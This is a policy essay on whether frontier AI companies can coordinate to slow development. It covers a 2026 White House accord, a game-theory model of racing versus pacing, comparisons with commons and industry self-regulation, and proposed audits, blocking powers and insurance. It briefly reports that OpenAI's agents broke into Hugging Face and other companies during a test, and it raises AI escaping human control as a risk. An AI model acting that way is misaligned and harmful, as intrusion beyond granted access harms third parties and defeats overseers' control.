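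Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar point about Anthropic, which was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay its sale of shares. OpenAI did postpone its sale, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do. Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators a company invites in can only report what they find. The nuclear industry's inspectors could likewise do little more than report problems at Peach Bottom until the federal regulator shut the plant.

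### The White House accord

On September 14, President Trump called the premise of the debate a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). On September 29, he signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The companies agreed that each would have four layers of control: technical safety controls, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to review compliance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called the accord voluntary. It creates no legal duties, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism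 and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which probably helps explain why Nvidia could sign. Nvidia sells the chips the others use to train their models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also disagreed with Amodei's essay.

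The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
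| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The companies set no date for finishing an audit. They will hire auditors a month before their internal minimum standards are due, and each company can decide how strict its standards are. The chemical industry's audits had the same weakness, since a company with modest goals could pass. AI companies also choose and pay their auditors, who may want to be hired again.

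Still, the deadlines make it easy to see which companies are late. The accord also includes Meta and SpaceX, whose leaders had done less than Amodei to invite outside checks on their work. If they hire serious auditors and publish the findings, the accord will have changed the behaviour of companies that weren't already doing so.

### Has anybody slowed down?

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence. With his follow-up essay, Amodei announced the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work can start immediately. He also said the wait might get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

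A 14-day wait delays a company's research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, 14 days of work with the old model would take a little over nine days with the new one, so the company loses less than five days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would delay research by 20 to 30 days.

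Anthropic's other steps, which Parekh (2026) lists in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, may be greater sacrifices. The company put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. It had moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". That seems right, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company with a three-month lead would give up half of it.

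Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, though they had fallen below their offer price the week before, and one day's trading is weak evidence. Shareholders may have liked the caution, or thought the delay too small to matter.

Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. They partly meet Sacks's challenge, and they came from a company that only nine months earlier had dropped its promise to pause alone. But the company that slowed down had itself called for a slowdown. OpenAI paused in July after an accident of its own, before there was any agreement to join. There is little public evidence that the accord or the September endorsements have made any other company delay a model.

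### A model of two firms

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh try to work out when rivals could sustain a slowdown without any government. They imagine two firms that care only about their profits. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress.

Safety also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The safety level can be thought of as the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below this level. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay too powerful until safety catches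 up.

Before any disaster, a firm earns

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Each company's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, two firms that are level on the threshold advance together at speed g, so they never take risks. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it.

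The danger can grow during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant risk that would make racing exactly as unprofitable as the growing one does. They then ask which way of playing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own plan while the other sticks to the same one:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
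| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Both cutoffs measure the cost of slowing down. A firm that drops from full speed to g gives up 1 − g of progress. If its rival keeps racing, the firm's profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. If the rival also slows down, the firm's profit growth falls by only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival takes less business away.

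The lower cutoff is therefore also the point at which the firms earn as much by pacing together as by racing together. Below it, neither firm would want an agreement. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game, in which both prefer pacing together but either will race if it expects the other to.

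The middle region widens as β rises, so whether the firms trust each other matters more when they compete harder for the same customers.

### Three levels of risk

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½. If one unit of time is ten years, racing adds 20 percent a year to a firm's profit, its rival's racing takes away 10 percent a year, and investors discount future profits by 30 percent a year. The cutoffs are then 5 percent and 10 percent a year.

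Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk is the same however far the firms are above the threshold. Pacing together is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing together is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + risk):

| Risk of disaster per year while racing | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.00 | 4.17 | Racing only |
| 9% | 4.00 | 3.45 | Both possible |
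| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | Pacing only |

The firms still race when the risk of disaster is 4 percent a year, or about one in three over ten years. They count only their own lost profits, and growth is worth more to them than safety. Someone would have to make them pay for the harm they might do to everyone else, because no amount of trust or monitoring would help here.

At 9 percent, trust matters a great deal. Suppose one firm is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is a year behind. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up in two years. What the leader earns depends on what happens next:

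| What the leader does | What the rival does after catching up | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Races | It never catches up | 3.45 |
| Slows down | Paces too | 3.70 |
| Slows down, then races again | Keeps racing | 3.40 |

If the leader slows down, it loses very little if the rival races and gains five times that amount if the rival slows down too. If its only choices are to slow down or race, it should slow down when it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will do the same. It needs far less trust than the four players did with their common pool, though each firm would still race if it were sure the other would.

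A slowdown also has to start early enough. If the two firms are level but already above the threshold, they have to pause and give up growth while safety catches up, and the danger continues in the meantime. At a constant risk of 9 percent, they will do this only if the wait is shorter than about 15 months. If it is longer, both do better by continuing to race.

### Hidden capabilities

In the analysis so far, each firm can see exactly what the other is doing. But AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and a firm's rival can see the capability only once it is deployed.

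A firm can now break the agreement and race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheat has a lead the rival can't close, because both are going at full speed. The threat of retaliation kept both firms in the agreement, but retaliation now comes too late to take the prize away. In the middle region, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough.

How short the delay must be depends heavily on the risk. In the same example, if the constant risk is above 10 percent a year, pacing survives any delay. At 9 percent, it can survive a delay of up to about six years. The limit falls to less than eleven months at 6 percent and about five months at 5.5 percent. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, including the growth of profits, each of these limits would be a tenth as long.

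This gives embedded evaluators a use that Karpf's criticism doesn't address. If they quickly told rivals that a company had broken its word, the rivals could respond before it got far ahead, and that prospect might deter the company without any fine. But the evaluators would have to report to competitors, or at least to the public, and antitrust lawyers tell competitors not to share details of unreleased products. The rivals would also be punishing the company by racing again, which endangers everybody.

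Anthropic's decision to hold back new releases reduces misuse by the public, but it also makes it harder for rivals to know what the company has built. Unless evaluators report on the unreleased models, rivals may suspect that Anthropic is racing in private.

### How far the model reaches

The model has only two firms, while six companies signed the White House accord and others are close behind them. In the example, the leader will slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that its one rival will cooperate, so a 60 percent chance is more than enough. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is only 13 percent, so a leader that still needed 17 percent would race. Cheating is also harder to detect among many companies, and racing to punish one cheat would punish the companies that kept their word too.

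The firms in the model also know how dangerous racing is and agree about it, but real executives don't. A company that puts the risk at 4 percent a year will race against one that puts it at 12 percent, and each may think the other is lying to gain an advantage. Even among people who are worried, risk estimates may be too low to change a selfish firm's decision. Hubinger's figure of 10 percent within ten years works out at about 1 percent a year, far below the 5 percent at which pacing becomes possible in the example. The relevant risk may be higher, because he said "above" 10 percent and because a disaster could ruin a company without killing everyone. The example's growth rates also aren't estimates for AI companies, and if capabilities raise profits faster than in the example, the cutoffs go up.

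Nobody can observe the safety threshold, either. The firms in the model always know when they are about to cross it, but Anthropic couldn't determine from its own tests whether its AI models had become dangerous. Two companies that both want to stay just below the threshold may disagree about where it is, and it is hard to tell an honest disagreement from cheating.

The assumption about safety progress may matter most. Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a firm gives up less by keeping to the speed of safety research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. At a risk of 4.5 percent, firms that would only have raced before would now pace. The model treats g as fixed, but real companies can raise it, as Anthropic is trying to do by moving staff from capabilities to safety. If they publish what they learn, their rivals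 benefit too, so the free rider problem returns in safety research.

Slowing down could also lower g. If safety research still depends on having more capable models, as Amodei thinks it did in 2023, a slowdown would hold back some of the research it was supposed to make time for. He responds that current models already give researchers more than enough to study.

Finally, the firms are assumed to run no risk from a model until they deploy it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a company that races in secret may endanger its rivals before they know it is racing.

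## What the working institutions share, and how frontier AI compares

Two AI companies deciding whether to slow down face much the same problem as herders who share a pasture. Each herder gains by adding a cow, but if they all do, the grass runs out. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had solved this problem themselves, some of them centuries ago. One of her main examples was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had described in detail.

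Törbel's families owned hay meadows individually but shared the high pasture, or alp, where their cows spent the summer. In 1483 they set up an association to manage it. A 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows there than he could feed over the winter. Winter feed came mostly from a family's own meadows, so nobody could get more of the shared grass by buying extra animals in the spring.

Cows are also hard to hide, and the villagers had to count them anyway because the association divided the summer's cheese by the number of cows each owner had. An official who caught someone with too many could fine them and keep half the money, which gave him a selfish reason to do an unpopular job. Outsiders who bought land in the village got no grazing rights with it. The villagers voted on the rules and elected the officials, and households owed maintenance work in proportion to the cattle they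 sent up. The land stayed productive for centuries.

### Testing Ostrom's principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared Törbel with other long-lived arrangements and with some that had failed. The successful communities had very different rules, so she looked for what the rules had in common and proposed eight design principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked them against 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures and water. They split three of the principles in two, which makes eleven conditions. Most case reports covered only some of these, so the totals differ:

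| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to what users put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
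| Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local bodies nested in larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Communities did better when they had monitors, and nearly always succeeded when the monitors answered to the users. In Nepal's Jylachitti forest, for example, households paid two guards themselves and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel forest, where the local authorities paid the guards and villagers didn't supervise them, people had begun to take too much wood.

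These comparisons can't prove that the conditions caused the success. In a study of 95 Indian forests, the ones with guards were in worse shape, apparently because villages hired guards once their trees were disappearing. Cox and colleagues also worked at Ostrom's university and accepted each researcher's description of a case. Researchers who had read her book may have found what they were looking for. But this bias can't be the whole explanation, because the 31 studies that never mentioned her principles supported them at least as well as the 60 that did.

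Most of the criticism has been theoretical. Some scholars think the principles are too rigid for herders who negotiate access as they move. Others think close-knit communities don't need penalties, and cite a district in Zimbabwe where people preferred to spend their time reaching agreement.

Applying the principles to an industry raises a different problem, because most of the people a chemical plant or an AI model might harm are outside the industry. Törbel's herders, by contrast, were protecting their own grass. A group of companies could satisfy every principle, with monitors who answered faithfully to the members, and still endanger everyone else, so an industry's monitors also have to answer to the public.

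### What Responsible Care lacked

The table compares six institutions with frontier AI as it stood at the end of 2026.

| | Research credit | Medical licences | INPO | Responsible Care, 1990s | Pilots' reports | Montreal Protocol | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors** | Millions of researchers | About a million US doctors | A few dozen companies | About 130 of 1,500 firms | Hundreds of thousands of pilots | Nearly 200 states, few producers | Perhaps a dozen companies |
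| **Can others see what they do?** | Findings yes, care rarely | Colleagues often can | Yes, on site | Emissions yes, practices rarely | Often only the pilot knows | Trade yes, secret production slowly | Released models partly, internal ones hardly |
| **Shared fate** | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong after Bhopal | Moderate | Strong but unequal | Strong in a disaster |
| **Penalty** | Lost credit or grants | Lost licence | Lost esteem, dearer insurance, closure | None in practice | Fine or suspension, waived for those who report | Lost trade | Small fines |
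| **Who enforces** | Colleagues, journals, funders | State boards | Peers, insurer, regulator | Trade association | Regulator | Other members | State attorneys general |
| **Cost of complying** | Low | High at entry | Often pays for itself | Low for accidents, high for pollution | Half an hour | Moderate, with substitutes | Low for audits, enormous for delay |
| **Do failures allow learning?** | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, at terrible local cost | Yes, from near misses | Yes, damage is slow | From small incidents |

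Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, did worse than INPO or the Montreal Protocol. The clearest difference is that free riders suffered for staying outside INPO or the treaty, while a chemical firm lost little by staying outside Responsible Care. Fear of one another's accidents doesn't explain the gap, because chemical companies felt it much as nuclear companies did. Nor does the number of members, because Responsible Care had far fewer than the Montreal Protocol.

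INPO and the treaty also checked things that mattered directly, whereas Responsible Care mostly asked companies to have procedures.

But INPO's standards and the treaty were also easier to comply with, since better-run reactors earn more money and CFCs had substitutes. There are too few cases to tell how much of their success came from the penalties and how much from the low cost of complying. Responsible Care's better record on accidents than on pollution suggests that cost matters a lot.

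The evidence that an institution changed its ordinary members is strongest for the Montreal Protocol, because reluctant governments joined and then accepted much stricter limits. The pilots' waiver gives even a selfish pilot a reason to report, and grant conditions made genome laboratories release their data. INPO probably changed its members too, though the regulator and experience also contributed. Medical licensing works largely by selecting who becomes a doctor, since boards so often fail to act against doctors who already have a licence. Journals' data badges and the AI companies' unilateral pledges seem mainly to have drawn in people who were already willing. Responsible Care did worse, because it attracted firms that polluted more and didn't get them to pollute less.

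### How frontier AI compares

The small number of companies is an advantage. Thomas expects that a regulatory body for frontier AI would have about a dozen members, and in April 2026 every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk. Their chief executives could meet in one room, like INPO's. But INPO's founders mostly had local monopolies, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. A dozen very rich companies can also put a lot of pressure on any government that tries to supervise them.

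AI companies are much harder to monitor. Outsiders can test a released model, but companies use their newest models internally first. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to Törbel's cows. It is expensive and fairly easy to count, and the new state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Counting cows worked because the cows themselves wore out the grass, but the amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its abilities and gives little indication of whether its developer can control it.

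The companies do seem to share the political consequences when one of them has an accident. Two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would cover all developers of the most advanced models, not just OpenAI, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Still, one company's embarrassing accident could send its customers to a competitor, which couldn't happen between utilities with separate territories.

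The rewards for cheating are also far bigger than in the other cases. A nuclear company that skipped an inspection might have gained a few weeks of electricity sales. An AI company that gets a few months ahead could win a large part of a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and some of its leaders expect much more. A penalty has to be large compared with this prize to deter cheating.

Finally, nuclear operators, airlines and ozone diplomats all had time to learn from their failures. Three Mile Island led to INPO, and the break-ins of 2026 gave the AI industry a similar warning while doing little harm. But near misses are most useful when the next accident will resemble the last one, and a much more capable model may fail in ways that today's models can't. If it permanently escapes human control, people won't be able to use what they learn from that failure.

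### The law in December 2026

No federal statute yet requires anyone to test or audit a frontier model, and the White House accord is voluntary. The binding rules come from three states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

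Only Illinois requires an audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that starting in 2027, companies must file disclosures with the state and protect whistleblowers, but the duties to have a safety framework and hire an auditor begin only in January 2028.

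An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

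The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The company chooses the thresholds for considering a model dangerous, and it can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. So Illinois risks repeating the mistake of the chemical industry's audits. An auditor who finds a serious problem can recommend improvements but can't stop a release.

The fines are small too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes.

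The states have more leverage through access to their markets. From January 2027, the engrossed Illinois bill forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few companies would give up that much of the market to avoid paperwork, which is why Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a national standard in practice. This approach somewhat resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, though the states are asking for much less.

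AI laws may require less because that is what can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills mirroring what companies already did became law, while the strictest failed. As with undemanding treaties, high compliance with such laws won't show that they changed anything.

Congress might replace these laws before the first Illinois audit. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require annual audits nationwide and stop states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

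The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws.

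### A self-regulator with legal powers

Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants to give the industry's group the legal force that Responsible Care never had. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm must join FINRA to trade securities for customers. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar its members. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

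For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Large rule changes would need the agency's approval within months, while small ones, such as an updated test, would take effect at once unless the agency suspended them. The forum could require minimum testing periods or a minimum share of revenue for safety.

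Suppose a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The developer would have to test it further before release. If the results were bad, the developer would have to fix the model or withhold it. If the developer released it anyway, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the forum did nothing.

This proposal mainly uses compulsory membership. A company that spends three months testing would no longer lose customers to one that skips the tests, because the rule would bind both. The proposal would also let rivals agree on safety standards, which they can't do now without risking a breach of antitrust law.

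The obvious worry is that companies would run the body for their own benefit. In finance, for example, economists found in 1994 that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept trading expensive for customers. FINRA's predecessor had failed to stop them, and after the scandal the SEC demanded more outsiders on the boards of self-regulators. Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comments would at least make this visible. He also thinks a dozen companies are easier to supervise than 3,000 brokers, and that compliance costs won't keep out competitors when a frontier model already costs billions.

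These are reasonable answers, but he doesn't address another difficulty created by the small number of companies. When FINRA expels a broker, its customers move to one of thousands of others. Expelling one of the three or four leading AI companies would disrupt businesses and government agencies that depend on its models, so the company might not believe the threat. A threat to suspend a single model would be more credible. The body also couldn't bind developers who operate only abroad, so it would remove the pressure from American rivals but not from China.

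### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act relies more on monitoring. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how a new official in the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations". Any developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, measured over three years, would have to retain one permanently. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company had reduced its catastrophic risks enough for a model's benefits to outweigh them. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

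This is much more demanding than the Illinois audit, because the verifier judges the danger itself as well as whether the company followed its own plan. A verifier that can inspect the company at any time could also detect a secret race, though under the bill it would report to officials rather than rivals.

The company pays the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. An accounting firm with 500 clients loses little if an honest report drives one away, but a verifier whose only clients are two AI companies would lose half its income. The small number of frontier companies helps in other ways but makes this conflict worse. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises related objections to a plan that OpenAI published in June. She argues that a private assessment industry would have to start from scratch, that government assessment could be faster and more independent,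 and that OpenAI's evaluator couldn't block a model anyway.

The bill addresses this by licensing the verifiers and having Congress's audit office report on their independence every year. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a dirty plant met the legal limit. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, auditors were instead assigned by lottery and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. An AI law could assign verifiers in the same way, but the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both leave the company to hire its own.

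Other versions reward companies for accepting outside checks. California's proposed SB 813 would give companies some protection from lawsuits if a licensed verifier approved their models. Under a related idea called private governance, companies would get similar protection by joining private standard-setting bodies. If one member had a serious lapse, the government could withdraw the protection from all of them. That would create shared fate by law and give members a good reason to keep out reckless companies. But both schemes are voluntary, so a reckless company could choose to go without the protection. Thomas points out that some of the private bodies might also have too few members for peer pressure to work.

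### The power to block a release

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Government-approved evaluators or a public agency would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, or make the company withdraw it.

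A few senators have discussed something similar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block certain models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. In September the senators were still arguing over who should run the tests and had published no text.

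Blocking a release works as a sanction even on companies that fines can't deter. If a reckless release would bring in $5 billion, a $3 million fine is a minor expense, but blocking the release denies the company the $5 billion. The penalty grows automatically with the revenue at stake, and it comes before the harm.

However, officials may not be able to tell which models to block. Anthropic's tests couldn't establish whether its own models were dangerous. So a great deal depends on who has the burden of proof. If experts still saw a 10 percent chance after testing that a model would help somebody cause a catastrophe, a law that blocks only models officials can prove dangerous would let it through. Requiring the developer to prove the model safe would stop it, and probably most other frontier models. Aviation regulators put the burden on the manufacturer, but they have decades of crashes and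 near misses to learn from.

Amodei accepts that the power needs limits, and wants to confine it to the four dangers and protect companies against political favouritism. The FRONTIER Act would give companies more protection. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

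These safeguards make political abuse less likely, but the government would also rarely use the power while the evidence was ambiguous, which is when Anthropic got stuck. However, the bill covers development and internal use as well as release. This matters because a company could otherwise keep a blocked model in its own data centres and use it to build the next one. Disobeying an order would bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, which a leading company could afford for a while, but deliberate violations would also be crimes, and the risk of prison may deter executives who would ignore a fine.

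### Insurance

Insurance would work through prices. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. It can lose only what it has, so it expects to lose $20 million a year, and a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $10 million a year to it. The same safeguard is worth $50 million a year to society as a whole. If the law made the company insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the safeguard would save the company $50 million a year in premiums. The company would then buy the safeguard whenever its benefit to society exceeded its price.

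Nobody sells that much insurance. Thomas points out that even the $500 million limit on private nuclear policies is less than the cover for a single airliner. With a policy of that size, halving the risk would lower the company's premium in this example by just $250,000 a year. Insurance also couldn't compensate anyone if a catastrophe left no survivors. Finally, insurers need past losses to set their prices, and there has never been an AI catastrophe.

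AI companies could raise the limit by sharing any losses above it, as reactor owners do, which would give each a financial reason to watch the others. Another proposal would have courts impose extra damages after near misses, so that a company paid for some of the risk while it was still able to. Thomas objects that someone would have to define a near miss in law, and the definition would soon be out of date.

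He is more positive about insurance as a supplement to regulation. For decades, insurers failed to improve their customers' cybersecurity because the data were secret and went out of date quickly. They have recently had some success by insisting on basics such as prompt software updates and a second login step. AI insurers could similarly refuse to cover a company that doesn't protect its models from theft or keep its test systems off the internet.
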